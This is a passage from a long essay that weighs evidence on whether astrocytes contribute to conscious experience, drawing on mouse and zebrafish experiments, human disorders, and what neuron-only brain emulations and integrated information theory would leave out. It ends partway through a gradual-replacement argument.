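*Norepinephrine links astrocytic activity to regulation of cortical state* reports a related effect in awake mice, based on recordings from the visual cortex as the animals became more or less aroused. Norepinephrine released during arousal makes cortical neurons less synchronized. Astrocytes signaled as this burst of neuronal activity was subsiding and the two hemispheres were becoming more synchronized again. Stimulating the α1A receptor, to which norepinephrine binds, however, increased synchrony. To resolve this apparent contradiction, the researchers deleted the receptor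 only from astrocytes, and concluded that these cells help the cortex return to a synchronized state.

Norepinephrine may therefore arouse the cortex quickly by acting on neurons, then calm it more slowly through astrocytes. The zebrafish that gave up swimming showed a similar sequence, first trying harder and then becoming passive once calcium had built up in their astroglia. This would also explain why astrocytic calcium is high during waking even though it doesn't keep the animal awake, since it would rise with arousal and help to limit it.

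The timing of astrocyte responses is a problem for the view that feelings are large rises in astrocytic calcium. When a loud noise startles a mouse, its fright should be strongest near the beginning, when its neurons are most aroused. But its astrocytes respond most as that arousal fades, so on this view the mouse would feel the most as its cortex was calming down.

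## Evidence on the contents of perception and memory

Activating astrocytes in the parabrachial nucleus can keep a mouse awake, which presumably affects whether it has experiences at all. This does not show that those astrocytes affect what it experiences. Robertson and Pereira both claim that astrocytes do more than control waking, so their theories need evidence about the contents of experience.

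A change of state can also alter how the brain processes sensory input. *Astrocyte-induced internal state transitions reshape brainwide sensory, integrative, and motor computations* (2026) describes activity across the brains of larval zebrafish that had given up swimming. While calcium in their astroglia was high, neurons responded more weakly to moving stripes, and the fish needed to see more motion before they swam again. They also prepared their movements more slowly. This looks like general disengagement, as in a drowsy person who sees, hears and reacts less well, rather than a change in one particular percept.

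### What would link astrocytes to content

One kind of evidence would come from keeping the stimulus fixed while the experience changes. If a woman's left eye sees only a house and her right eye only a face, she usually sees the house for a few seconds, then the face, then the house again. Psychologists call this binocular rivalry. Cells linked to her experience should change their activity when it switches, unlike cells that merely register the two images.

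The other kind of evidence would be a specific change in perception after researchers alter astrocytes. If altering astrocytes in the color areas of a person's cortex made everything look gray to her, but didn't change her alertness or how she perceived shapes and sounds, those astrocytes would matter to her experience of color.

Neither result would show that astrocytes are constituents of experience, since either could occur if astrocytes were only modulators. For example, an astrocyte's activity might change with the percept just because the activity of the surrounding neurons does.

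### Tuned astrocytes in ferrets and mice

Schummers and colleagues (2008) reported sharply tuned astrocytes in the visual cortex of young ferrets. The cells' preferred orientations formed an orderly map across the cortex, as those of neurons do, according to *Glia Regulate the Development, Function, and Plasticity of the Visual System*. The astrocytes also responded to a narrower range of stripe spacings than neurons did. Their calcium responses depended on the transporters that take up glutamate, so the astrocytes were probably responding to glutamate from nearby neurons.

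Results in mice differ. Asada, Ujita and colleagues (2015), in *Subtle modulation of ongoing calcium dynamics in astrocytic microdomains by sensory inputs*, filmed astrocytes in the visual cortex of awake mice and found that most of their calcium activity was spontaneous. Visual stimuli made the active spots larger but no more frequent, and the responses showed no apparent preference for orientation. A toxin that blocks action potentials abolished the visual responses.

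*Astrocyte Calcium Responses to Sensory Input* suggests that the layout of the neurons could explain the difference between ferrets and mice. In ferrets, neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns, so an astrocyte is surrounded mostly by neurons that share a preference. In mice, neurons with different preferences are mixed together. An astrocyte that responds to the combined activity around it would therefore be tuned in a ferret but not in a mouse. A threshold for calcium rises could also explain the sharper tuning in ferrets, because it would remove the weaker responses to lines slightly off the preferred angle.

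Astrocytic tuning looks like a summary of neuronal activity. Mice can learn to tell orientations apart, so if their astrocytes really are untuned, perceiving orientation does not require tuned astrocytes. But Asada and colleagues may have missed faint signals in the finest processes. The ferret study doesn't link the astrocytes to experience, because it changed the lines on the screen rather than how an unchanging image looked.

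### Telling fine sandpaper from coarse

Ahmadpour, Kantroo and colleagues (2024) provide evidence of the second kind in *Cortical astrocyte N-methyl-D-aspartate receptors influence whisker barrel activity and sensory discrimination*. They used a virus to reduce the number of NMDA receptors on astrocytes in the part of the mouse cortex that receives whisker signals. Messenger RNA for an essential part of the receptor fell by 70 percent in the treated astrocytes. The team then vibrated single whiskers for eight seconds while filming calcium in the astrocytes and neurons of awake mice.

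| Cells filmed | Active spots without vibration | Active spots during vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Normal astrocytes | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| Astrocytes with fewer NMDA receptors | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Neurons near normal astrocytes | 8.5 | 15.8 |
| Neurons near astrocytes with fewer NMDA receptors | 12.4 | 10.1 |

The averages in the table are adjusted for the size of the cortical area that serves one whisker. Vibration nearly doubled the number of active spots in normal astrocytes and in the neurons around them. Near the treated astrocytes, neurons were more active at rest, and vibration did not activate any more of them. They were also less synchronized during vibration, when neurons normally become more synchronized. These changes made the response to a touch stand out less from background activity.

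To test perception, the team let mice explore two objects covered in the same sandpaper, then replaced one with an object covered in a different grade. Mice tend to spend longer exploring a new texture if they notice the change. When the grains differed by 32 micrometers, untreated mice preferred the new texture, but treated mice showed almost no preference. When the grains differed by about 200 micrometers, both groups noticed the change. The treated mice also recognized new objects that differed in color and shape, so a general loss of memory or curiosity is unlikely to explain the result. The groups were small, with six mice each in the fine-texture test.

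This change is fairly specific, affecting only fine differences felt with the whiskers in otherwise alert animals. To test how it came about, the team removed the window over the cortex and applied a form of ATP that enzymes break down slowly. After 20 minutes, the neurons responded much more normally and the mice could again distinguish the fine textures, although the astrocytes' calcium responses did not recover.

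The ATP experiment favors the modulator view. Restoring neuronal function restored the mice's ability to discriminate textures, although the astrocytic signals were still missing. The cortex also received a steady supply of ATP. If that was enough, astrocytes don't need to supply ATP in time with each touch for the mouse to feel the difference, which counts against a role reading that gives them a moment-to-moment part in touch. A supporter of the property reading could say that the mice discriminated the textures with less feeling, but nothing in their behavior supports this. The supporter could also say that the remaining astrocytic signals were sufficient, which is possible because the treatment left some receptors in place and spontaneous calcium signals continued.

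Ahmadpour and colleagues also filmed neurons in mice without IP3R2 and found that vibrating the whiskers recruited and synchronized the neurons normally. The whole-cell calcium rises that these mice lack therefore seem unnecessary for this response, but the smaller signals that depend on NMDA receptors help regulate it.

### Disconnecting astrocytes in the visual system

The superior colliculus is a midbrain structure that uses visual and other sensory signals to guide movements, such as turning toward an object or freezing. *Astroglial networks control visual responses of superior collicular neurons and sensory-motor behavior* (Visser, Milior and colleagues, 2024) reported unusually large astrocyte networks there. A tracer injected into one astrocyte reached about 630 cells, compared with about 140 in the visual cortex.

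The team then bred mice in which a drug reduces connexins 30 and 43, the main gap-junction proteins of astrocytes. In the colliculus, the two proteins fell by about 75 and 90 percent. The team gave the drug after the visual system had developed, and the retinas still worked normally. Neurons in the colliculus normally form a map of the visual field, in which neighboring cells respond to neighboring places. In the treated mice, about half of this map was no longer reliable, and electrical responses to stimulation in slices of the colliculus were about half their usual size.

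Disconnecting the astrocytes also changed behavior. A running mouse usually pauses when a light flashes overhead. Three flashes within a second reduced running speed by 81 percent on average in six control mice, but by only 8 percent in six mice with disconnected astrocytes.

The mice may still have seen the flashes properly despite this result, because the colliculus can guide behavior without conscious vision. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects they say they cannot see, an ability called blindsight, and the colliculus is one likely route for the signals. A mouse could therefore see a flash and fail to stop, or stop without seeing it. The drug also acted throughout the body, so the change in behavior may not have come only from the colliculus. Visser and colleagues recorded the maps under anesthesia, so a normal map can exist in an animal that probably experiences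 nothing.

The visual cortex results matter more for Robertson's theory, because he would expect the experience to occur there. The treatment also disconnected astrocytes in this area, but the map of the visual field and the neurons' electrical responses did not change. If the astrocyte network directed how the cortex handles visual information, disconnecting it might have changed them. Robertson could reply that neurons produce the map within one area, while the network unites areas. The experiment did not test whether the mice could combine sights with sounds. Still, the mice ran around their enclosure with much weaker connections between their astrocytes, which is awkward for a theory in which the network directs behavior.

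### Gamma rhythms and new objects

Gamma rhythms are fast fluctuations in the brain's electrical activity at roughly 25 to 80 cycles per second. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990 that these rhythms help bind features into a conscious percept. If astrocytes sustain gamma rhythms, they might contribute to binding without a calcium wave crossing the brain.

In *Astrocytes contribute to gamma oscillations and recognition memory* (2014), Lee, Ghetti and colleagues made astrocytes produce part of the tetanus toxin, which stops vesicles from releasing their contents. In slices of hippocampus, a drug that imitates acetylcholine set off gamma rhythms that lasted about 1.8 seconds normally and 0.3 seconds when astrocytes contained the toxin. Adding a chemical that activates glutamate receptors brought the rhythms back to 2.1 seconds. As with ATP in the whisker experiments, a steady chemical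 supply from outside made up for what the astrocytes had stopped releasing.

The team then bred mice in which they could switch the toxin on and off. With the toxin on, awake mice had markedly weaker gamma rhythms and did poorly at recognizing new objects, but their working memory and fear conditioning were normal. Both problems disappeared when the toxin was off. The Salk Institute's *Memory relies on astrocytes, the brain’s lesser known cells* describes astrocytes as supplying "the right environment" for gamma waves, which fits a role as an enabling condition or a modulator.

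Terrence Sejnowski, a member of the team, told Scientific American (*Brainwaves' Propagation May Hinge on Glial Cells*) that the work showed gamma rhythms to be necessary for recognizing new objects. This claim is slightly too strong, because the toxin blocked astrocytic release, not gamma itself, and the loss of release could have weakened the rhythms and impaired recognition independently. Astrocytes can also affect rhythms in other ways, and *Generating Brain Waves, the Power of Astrocytes* (Buskila, Bellot-Saez and Morley, 2019) emphasizes their control of potassium.

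The object test reveals little about perception, because a mouse that treats a new object like an old one may see both well but have forgotten the old one. The mice also stayed conscious, as the Scientific American article notes. That would count against the view that consciousness requires full-strength gamma rhythms, but not against Crick and Koch's view, because the toxin weakened the rhythms without abolishing them.

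### Astrocytes and the recall of fear

In neuroscience, an "engram" is a group of neurons that change when an animal learns something and become active again when it remembers. Two research teams have recently looked for similar groups of astrocytes. Both used *Fos*, a gene that many cells switch on after strong stimulation, to label the astrocytes involved in an experience so that they could manipulate them later.

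Williamson and colleagues (2024) labeled hippocampal astrocytes in mice that learned to fear a place where they received shocks. About 2 to 4 percent of hippocampal astrocytes switched on *Fos*, according to *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity*. When the researchers later activated these astrocytes, the mice showed signs of remembering the fear in a different place. Deleting *Fos* from astrocytes disrupted learning and recall. *Recent optical approaches for anatomical and functional dissection of neuron–astrocyte circuitry* reports that the labeled astrocytes had larger and longer calcium signals and preferentially interacted with engram neurons.

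In *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory*, Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues (2025) got a different result at the learning stage. They let mice get used to the chamber for three days before giving them shocks. The shocks then barely increased the number of labeled astrocytes, but returning the mice to the chamber a day later increased it strongly, especially in the amygdala, a region important for fear. Without those three days, many astrocytes switched on *Fos* during learning too, including some in the hippocampus. Dewa and colleagues suggest that astrocytes in the earlier study were responding to an unfamiliar place. That could explain why those cells were labeled but not, by itself, why activating them brought back the fear, although their closeness to engram neurons might.

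The recall effect depended on norepinephrine and on neurons in the amygdala. After the shocks, astrocytes gradually made more receptors for norepinephrine. When the mice returned to the chamber, norepinephrine and signals from local engram neurons reached the astrocytes together, and some astrocytes switched on *Fos*. Silencing either source of signals reduced the number of astrocytes that switched on *Fos*.

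The team then weakened signaling in the labeled astrocytes of 11 mice. At a second recall test, these mice froze less than at the first, while 13 control mice froze about the same amount at both. Giving astrocytes extra β1 receptors, which bind norepinephrine, had the opposite effect. After a single weak shock, mice with the extra receptors froze a normal amount at the first test and more than controls at the second. After three shocks, they also froze more in a chamber where they had never been shocked, so their memory had become less precise.

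Astrocytes thus seem to influence how lasting and how specific a memory is. The commentary *Beyond neurons* (Bakr and Salama, 2026) describes the labeled astrocytes as traces that recall can reactivate. Dewa and colleagues more cautiously write that the astrocytes may not encode the particular experience as neurons do, because interfering with them left the first recall unchanged. The silencing experiment supports this only weakly, since the first recall labels the cells. The extra-receptor experiment supports it better, because the receptors were there from the start.

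The Salk Institute's *Brain’s astrocytes play starring role in long-term memory* (2019) reports that mice without IP3R2 learned three tasks as well as normal mice and still performed well a day or two later. After two to four weeks, however, they made more than twice as many errors in a maze. Large calcium rises therefore appear to matter much more for preserving memories over weeks than for using recent ones.

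### Why freezing is not enough

All the fear experiments measured freezing, but fear can affect behavior without conscious memory of its cause. In 1911, the psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient with severe amnesia whose hand he had pricked with a hidden pin. She later refused to shake his hand but couldn't say why. A mouse that freezes may be reliving the shock, feeling afraid without remembering anything, or reacting without feeling.

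Storing a memory also differs from experiencing it. A man who is asleep or thinking about lunch still has memories of his childhood home stored in his brain, but he experiences them only when he remembers. If astrocytes help keep such memories stable for weeks, they contribute to what he can remember, but this does not show that they contribute to what he is experiencing now.

The experiments that trigger recall come closer to present experience, but activating hippocampal astrocytes also reactivated the engram neurons. Supporters of neuron-only theories would say that the neurons produced the memory and the astrocytes only prompted them, as a familiar smell might.

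### Diseases that begin in astrocytes

Disorders of human astrocytes might seem more informative because people can report their experiences. In hepatic encephalopathy, a failing liver lets ammonia build up in the blood and enter the brain. Astrocytes remove much of it by turning it into glutamine, and may swell as a result. Patients become inattentive and confused, have disturbed sleep, and in severe cases fall into a coma.

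Most of these symptoms concern the patient's general state, but one early sign looks more like a change in content. Even mildly affected patients tend to see a flickering light as steady at rates where healthy people still see the flicker. This might reflect slower processing in the visual system. Ammonia also affects neurons directly, and impaired astrocytes may clear potassium and glutamate less well, so studying the disease cannot separate a signaling role for astrocytes from their housekeeping role.

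In neuromyelitis optica, antibodies usually attack a water channel on astrocytes, and the patient may go blind while remaining fully alert. Even such a specific loss can be misleading evidence about astrocytes' role in perception, because the damage is often in the optic nerve. The injury there spreads to myelin and axons, so signals from the eye no longer reach the brain.

Electrical stimulation and functional MRI in humans also cannot separate the contributions of astrocytes from those of neurons. Stimulating an awake patient's visual cortex can make her see flashes, but the current reaches both types of cell. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which both types help to regulate.

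### Comparing touches that mice notice and miss

None of these perceptual experiments compared astrocytic activity when an animal noticed a stimulus with activity when it missed the same stimulus. Most of the methods for doing this in mice already exist. Researchers could train a mouse to lick one spout when it feels a whisker move and another when it feels nothing, then make the movement so faint that the mouse notices it about half the time. They would image neurons and the fine processes of astrocytes at the same time, using indicators attached to the astrocytes' membranes.

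Arousal would be the main confound, because an alert mouse notices more touches and also releases more norepinephrine, which raises astrocytic calcium whether or not the mouse feels anything. Researchers would need to compare noticed and missed touches at similar levels of norepinephrine, pupil size and movement. They should also make the mouse wait before responding, so that licking doesn't cause the difference in calcium, and look for astrocytic signals that begin within a few hundred milliseconds of the touch. Of the known astrocytic calcium signals, only the fast local ones are likely to begin that soon.

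These signals are unreliable, so the experiment would need many trials. Suppose that a spot on an astrocyte becomes active on 30 percent of noticed touches and 20 percent of missed ones. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of trials of each kind would be about

7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

Matching the trials for arousal would raise the number that the researchers have to record, because they would discard many.

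If astrocytes behaved the same way on noticed and missed touches, they would be poor candidates for carrying the content of touch, at least through calcium. If they differed, researchers could compare trials on which the recorded neurons had responded alike. If the difference then disappeared, that would suggest the astrocytes had been tracking the neurons' activity. If it remained, researchers could suppress the astrocytic signal and supply ATP, as Ahmadpour and colleagues did. If the mouse still noticed faint touches as often as before, its reports would not depend on that signal.

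## What neuron-only models and brain emulations would leave out

Most computer models of the brain are neuron-only models, whose variables describe neurons and synapses but not glial cells. Omitting glia could be a serious gap in a brain emulation, a computer simulation meant to copy a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its mental functions. Some people hope that an emulation of a person would have experiences like that person's. If astrocytes contribute to experience, a neuron-only emulation might lack those experiences, even if it talked just like the person.

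### The omission argument

The worry amounts to an argument:

1. Astrocytes contribute something that experience needs.
2. A neuron-only model contains no astrocytes.
3. Nothing else in the model supplies what they contribute.
4. Therefore, the model lacks something that experience needs.

Premise 2 is true by definition. Premise 3 is easiest to deny if astrocytes are only an enabling condition, clearing potassium and glutamate and supplying fuel. A simulated neuron needs no fuel, and potassium builds up around it only if the programmer writes an equation for that. *Astrocyte-induced positive integrated information in neuroglial ensembles* (Kanakov, Gordleeva and colleagues, 2018) uses a model in which the voltage at which potassium stops flowing across a neuron's membrane is fixed at −77 millivolts. In living tissue, this voltage depends on how much potassium is outside the cell, and doubling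 that amount would raise it by about 18 millivolts. Keeping it constant assumes that something clears potassium perfectly. A neuron-only model that makes the same assumption includes the effect of astrocytes' housekeeping without simulating astrocytes. It would need to simulate the housekeeping only to imitate a brain in which the housekeeping varies or fails.

If astrocytes are modulators, they contribute by changing what neurons do. A neuron-only model would then lack their contribution only if its neurons behaved differently from real ones, which researchers can check. Even an inaccurate model might still have experiences. Someone who skips her morning coffee still has them, and an emulation without astrocytic modulation might have different experiences from the original.

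On the role reading, simulating neurons accurately is not enough, because experience consists partly in the role that astrocytes play. Premise 3 is false if another part of the model plays that role, for example by integrating signals from the simulated neurons over many seconds. It is true if the modelers only correct the simulated neurons with a recording of past astrocyte activity, because then nothing in the model plays the role, as in the red apple case.

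On the property reading, premise 3 is true of every ordinary computer program, because running equations about calcium does not produce a calcium wave. Adding astrocytes to the program would not produce one either, so the objection applies as much to an emulation that tracks every astrocyte in the brain as it does to a neuron-only model.

### The same wiring, different firing

A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons. Researchers have complete connectomes for the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, but the largest detailed maps in mice and humans cover about a cubic millimeter (Zanichelli, Schons et al., *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*). Marc Freeman, whose group studies astrocytes in flies, told Quanta Magazine that such maps cannot by themselves explain how the brain works. He said neurons can show "dramatic changes in firing patterns" while the connections between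 them stay the same.

The model by Kanakov and colleagues uses a simple rule that shows how this could happen. When calcium in an astrocyte exceeds 0.2 micromolar, the connections it controls change according to

effective strength = baseline strength × (1 + *g* × calcium)

where *g* sets how strongly astrocytes affect synapses. With *g* = 6, one of the values they used, a calcium level of 0.5 micromolar makes a connection four times as strong. An input that was too weak to make the next neuron fire might now succeed, though the connectome is unchanged. Real astrocytes can also weaken synapses, as norepinephrine made them do in the mouse experiments published in 2025.

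Adding astrocytes to the map doesn't solve the problem if the map lists only pairs of connected cells. Peña-Garcia, Peña-Garcia and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mathematical Representation of the Structure of Neuron-Glia Networks* that different networks of neurons and astrocytes can have identical lists of pairs. For example, suppose neurons A and B each send signals to neurons C and D, and each connection has one of two astrocytes, X or Y, beside it.

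| Connection | Astrocyte in one network | Astrocyte in another network |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | X | Y |
| A to D | Y | X |
| B to C | Y | X |
| B to D | X | Y |

In both networks, neurons A and B each send signals to both astrocytes, and both astrocytes act on neurons C and D. A list of connected pairs of cells is therefore the same for both networks. But if astrocyte X becomes active, it strengthens the connections beside it, which are A to C and B to D in one network, and A to D and B to C in the other. A map can distinguish the networks only if it records which astrocyte accompanies which synapse.

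Electron microscope images often contain this information, because they show astrocytes as well as neurons. But they show little about molecules, such as how many norepinephrine receptors an astrocyte has. Zanichelli and colleagues describe expansion microscopy as a way to recover some of this molecular information. It physically enlarges the tissue while preserving labels on its proteins.

Researchers probably can't work out the astrocyte network from the neurons, either. The Transmitter's *The silent majority* describes an astrocyte network that shrank by about half and formed links to entirely different places in the cortex. Researchers would not necessarily have predicted this change from neuronal anatomy. For a theory like Robertson's, in which the links between astrocytes matter in their own right, even a perfect neuronal connectome would omit the most important connections.

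### When a slow variable is enough

A neuron-only model can sometimes include the effects of astrocytes without including the cells. Suppose that norepinephrine makes astrocytes weaken a synapse. The modeler can give the synapse an extra variable *m*, the fraction by which it is currently weakened:

effective strength = baseline strength × (1 − *m*)

d*m*/d*t* = (*k* × *a* − *m*) / *τ*

Here *a* is the activity of the neurons that release norepinephrine, *k* sets the size of the effect, and *τ* sets how slowly it develops. If *τ* is 20 seconds and *a* jumps to a steady level, the weakening reaches 39 percent of its final size after 10 seconds and 95 percent after a minute. Astrocytes cause this delay in the brain, but the model has no variable for them.

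Modelers already do something similar for other slow changes. Synapses often weaken or strengthen briefly after repeated use, and models usually capture this with one to three extra variables per synapse. Papo and Buldú discuss a more general reason leaving out cellular detail might be harmless. In physics, very different materials can show the same large-scale behavior, and a simple model can then predict that behavior without describing their parts. Papo and Buldú treat how far this applies to brains as an open question.

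Representing astrocytes indirectly in a neuron-only model works best when their effects depend only on activity that the model already includes. It is less suitable when astrocytes also respond to blood supply or inflammation, or have calcium signals that no neuron triggered. Adding random fluctuations might reproduce how often such signals occur, but not when a particular one occurs in a particular brain. A variable that tracks only one synapse also cannot show how activity at other synapses affects that synapse through a shared astrocyte.

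*Integrated Information in the Spiking-Bursting Stochastic Model* (Kanakov, Gordleeva and Zaikin, 2019) takes this simplification to an extreme by replacing a whole group of astrocytes with a single switch. When the switch is on, every neuron fires in a burst, and when it is off, the neurons fire at random. In the team's earlier work, the switch model closely matched a detailed simulation in which every neuron was connected to every other, except when background stimulation was low. It failed when the neurons were connected at random and one of them was inhibitory. Both simulated networks had only six neurons and six astrocytes, so even in networks this small, the wiring can determine whether a simple substitute is good enough.

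A slow variable may also predict normal behavior but fail to predict the effects of an intervention. For example, a model of a zebrafish could count failed attempts to swim forward and use the total to determine when the fish gives up. Real fish keep swimming if a laser has disabled their astroglia. To reproduce this, the modelers would have to know that the counter represents those cells and switch it off. On the role reading, this might not matter for experience. If the counter interacts with the neurons as the astroglia do, the model includes the relevant function even though it has no astroglia.

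### Simulations with astrocytes in them

Some groups do build astrocytes into their models. In *Modeling neuron-astrocyte interactions in neural networks using distributed simulation*, Jiang, Aćimović and colleagues (2025) developed a framework for networks of up to a million cells and added it to NEST, a free simulator of spiking neurons. At the cell density of the human temporal cortex sample described earlier, a million cells would fill about 18 cubic millimeters.

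Calcium in each simulated astrocyte follows much the same equations as in the model by Polykretis and colleagues, with added random fluctuations. When a neuron fires at a synapse beside the astrocyte, IP3 rises by a fixed amount and then fades. If calcium exceeds a threshold, the astrocyte sends a slow inward current to its target neurons:

current = connection strength × *a* × ln(calcium above the threshold, in nanomolar)

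The current is zero when calcium is less than 1 nanomolar above the threshold. The user can adjust the current's size with the scaling factor *a*. Because of the logarithm, the current grows slowly once calcium is well above the threshold. Increasing the excess from 100 to 200 nanomolar raises the current by only about 15 percent.

The program must also match astrocytes to synapses. It first connects the neurons, then gives some of the excitatory connections an astrocyte from a pool available to the receiving neuron. The user sets the size of the pool and the probability that a connection gets an astrocyte. This method produces the three-way links that a list of pairs leaves out.

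Jiang and colleagues tested the framework by dividing neurons into separate territories, each with one astrocyte. When they suppressed transmission between neurons, those in the same territory still tended to fire together, as experiments had suggested they would. This is hard to reproduce in a model where neurons affect one another only through synapses. With transmission restored, strengthening the input from neurons to astrocytes could switch the whole network from uncoordinated firing to shared bursts. Even during the bursts, neurons in the same territory were more synchronized than neurons across the network. The same was true when a neuron could belong to several overlapping territories.

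These results show what astrocytes could do if they act on neurons as the model assumes. The team chose slow inward currents partly because earlier models had used them widely, but later experiments have cast doubt on whether astrocytes cause these currents. The model leaves out the better-supported route from norepinephrine to ATP and adenosine. Its calcium equations also have no term for gap junctions, so the astrocytes do not form a network of their own. As it stands, the framework is useful for studying modulation, but it can't represent Robertson's shared voltage or a calcium wave spreading from cell to cell.

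### Glia in plans for brain emulation

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published an influential roadmap for whole brain emulation, with informal estimates of which biological features an emulation would need. They judged it "possible" that emulations would need glia, and expected only minor problems in adding them. They considered the spinal cord "likely" to be needed and undiscovered neuromodulators "very likely".

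The roadmap estimates that an emulation would need at least ten times as much storage if glia process information in fine detail. This figure may be too high if it rests on the old belief that glia outnumber neurons ten to one. But storage also depends on how many variables each cell needs, and an astrocyte with thousands of independent processes could need far more than a simple model neuron.

The extra computation might be modest because most astrocytic signals are slow. If a program updated neurons every tenth of a millisecond and astrocytes every 10 milliseconds, it would update each astrocyte variable a hundredth as often as each neuron variable. The fast local signals discovered since the roadmap appeared begin about 120 milliseconds after the neurons respond, so even they would probably not need much shorter time steps.

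The roadmap lists glia and neuromodulators separately, but they may be difficult to separate. It calls modeling all modulatory interactions "probably crucial" because neuromodulators affect mood, learning and consciousness. In the mouse slices, norepinephrine weakened synapses through astrocytes. If that is common in living brains, an emulation that includes norepinephrine but not astrocytes would get norepinephrine's effects wrong, unless other variables compensated. Anyone who rates neuromodulators as very likely to be necessary should therefore rate the effects of astrocytes higher than "possible".

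Scanning a brain for emulation would probably destroy it, and the roadmap warns that the calcium levels at the time of death might be lost. This would probably erase recent memories at most, according to the roadmap, since people can recover from comas and near-drownings in which brain activity briefly stopped. Under Pereira's theory, losing one calcium wave would not prevent the emulation from being conscious, provided that it could produce new ones. On the property reading it could not, because its calcium would exist only as numbers in a computer's memory.

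Researchers have not settled whether brain emulations need to include glia. Zanichelli and colleagues list glia among the details whose importance remains poorly understood, and focus instead on the electrical activity of single neurons, their connections and the molecules that distinguish cell types. On their scale of biological detail, even the most detailed level for cell types only "possibly" includes non-neuronal cells. They also count a model as a "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons, so a model with no astrocytes could qualify.

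They explicitly leave consciousness aside, so this is a judgment about what a technical project should measure. They plan to find out which details matter in small animals before attempting mammals. Larval zebrafish would be good animals for testing whether astroglia matter. Researchers could fit one model with astroglia and one without to recordings of ordinary swimming, then see which better predicts when a fish gives up.

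### Integrated information in six neurons and six astrocytes

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, offers a possible link between such models and consciousness. According to the theory, a conscious system must be integrated, meaning that as a whole it does something that its parts do not do separately. Researchers have devised several measures of integration. The one that Kanakov and colleagues used in 2018 asks how well a system's present state predicts its state a moment later. For a system divided into parts A and B,

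integration = information from the whole − information from A − information from B

"Information" here is the number of bits that a system's present state provides about its own next state. For example, two cells might each start on or off at random and swap states at every step. Their combined present state predicts their combined next state perfectly, so it provides 2 bits. Either cell's present state alone provides no information about that cell's next state, which comes from the other cell. The integration is therefore 2 bits.

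If two cells are always in the same state and never change it, the pair provides 1 bit of information about its future, but so does each cell, so the measure gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The result is negative because the formula subtracts the same information twice. In a larger system, researchers calculate the measure for every way of dividing the system into two and report the value for the weakest division, after adjusting for how varied the parts' states are.

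Kanakov and colleagues simulated six neurons and six astrocytes. Each astrocyte affected the outgoing connections of one neuron and exchanged calcium and IP3 with neighboring astrocytes. Random pulses kept the neurons active. One network had five excitatory neurons and one inhibitory neuron, linked by ten randomly placed connections. The other had six excitatory neurons, all connected to one another. The team recorded whether each neuron fired in successive windows of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. Each result drew on almost six days of simulated time.

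Integrated information generally increased when astrocytes had a stronger effect on synapses. In the randomly connected network, it was slightly positive even when astrocytes had no effect on synapses, so they were not strictly necessary for a positive value. In the fully connected network, where astrocytes caused shared bursts, it was negative at low background stimulation and positive only at higher levels.

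Random firing helps because it makes a single neuron an unreliable sign of a burst. Suppose that all six neurons fire during a burst, that bursts fill a fifth of the windows, and that each neuron otherwise has an even chance of firing. If an observer watches one neuron and it fires, the probability of a burst is only a third. If she watches three and they all fire, it is two thirds, and if she watches all six and they all fire, it is 94 percent. Since bursts tend to last, recognizing one helps predict what comes next, and the whole network reveals it better than any part does. Without background firing, a single neuron would carry as much information about the burst as all six.

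This also explains why the effect disappears in large networks of this kind. In a network of a thousand neurons, 999 reveal a burst almost as well as all of them, so the last one adds almost nothing. Kanakov and colleagues suggest that more complex activity, like that of the randomly connected network, might avoid the problem, but they did not test this because the calculation becomes too demanding as networks grow.

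The team calculated integration from the firing of the neurons alone, so the astrocytes influenced the result but were not part of the measured system. The finding therefore fits the view that astrocytes are modulators, and gives no reason to treat them as constituents. A simple random switch that sometimes makes all the neurons burst can also produce a positive value. The researchers conclude that this value "must have no connection to consciousness", and present it as a possible counterexample to the original purpose of the measure.

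In the later paper, Kanakov and colleagues checked whether the result depended on the measure's unusual ability to become negative. They compared it with another measure that is never negative. The second measure rose rapidly around the point where the first became positive, so the two agreed about when the model became more integrated. But both measure statistical patterns in the activity a system happens to show, whereas the theory concerns causes, including how a system would respond if something put it into other states.

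### Why the theory would not credit the computer

Even if the simulated cells had a high value on every measure, integrated information theory would not imply that the computer running them was conscious. In the theory, experience belongs to a physical system whose parts directly affect one another in an integrated way. The computer's physical parts are mostly transistors, and each one directly affects only a few others. A processor reads stored numbers, calculates new ones and writes them back, usually a small fraction at a time, so no part of the computer affects another the way an astrocyte affects a synapse.

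Tononi and Christof Koch therefore argued in 2015 that even an accurate simulation of a human brain on an ordinary computer would have little or no experience. Adding astrocytes to the simulation would change the program but leave the transistors connected as before. The theory might imply otherwise for a machine with separate physical parts for neurons and astrocytes, if those parts affected one another as the cells do.

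The theory thus combines elements of both readings. Like the role reading, it doesn't require calcium. But it requires physical parts to fill the causal roles, whereas many functionalists think a running program can fill them. The theory remains controversial, and someone who rejects it can still think that the right program would have experiences.

### Replacing astrocytes one at a time

In his 1995 paper *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that a person's experience would survive if her neurons were replaced one by one with silicon chips that did the same job. The argument extends to replacing an astrocyte with a tiny device that takes up potassium and glutamate, responds to norepinephrine and releases ATP exactly as the cell would. The device would also pass IP3 and calcium through gap junctions where it borders living astrocytes. Inside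 the device, a processor would calculate the cell's responses without any calcium signal.

A surgeon replaces one astrocyte with such a device, then another, until none are left. The devices no longer have living astrocytes as neighbors, so they can exchange electronic signals instead of ions. The argument then runs:

1. Each device affects the surrounding cells as the original astrocyte would have done.
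2. The person's neurons therefore behave as before, and so does she.
3. If she has lost her experience by the end, it either vanished at a single replacement or faded over many.
4. It would not vanish at a single replacement, because one astrocyte among billions is too small a part of the brain to make that difference.
5. It would not fade, because a rational, attentive person would not lose her experience bit by bit while continuing to believe that nothing had changed.
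6. Therefore, she has not lost her experience.

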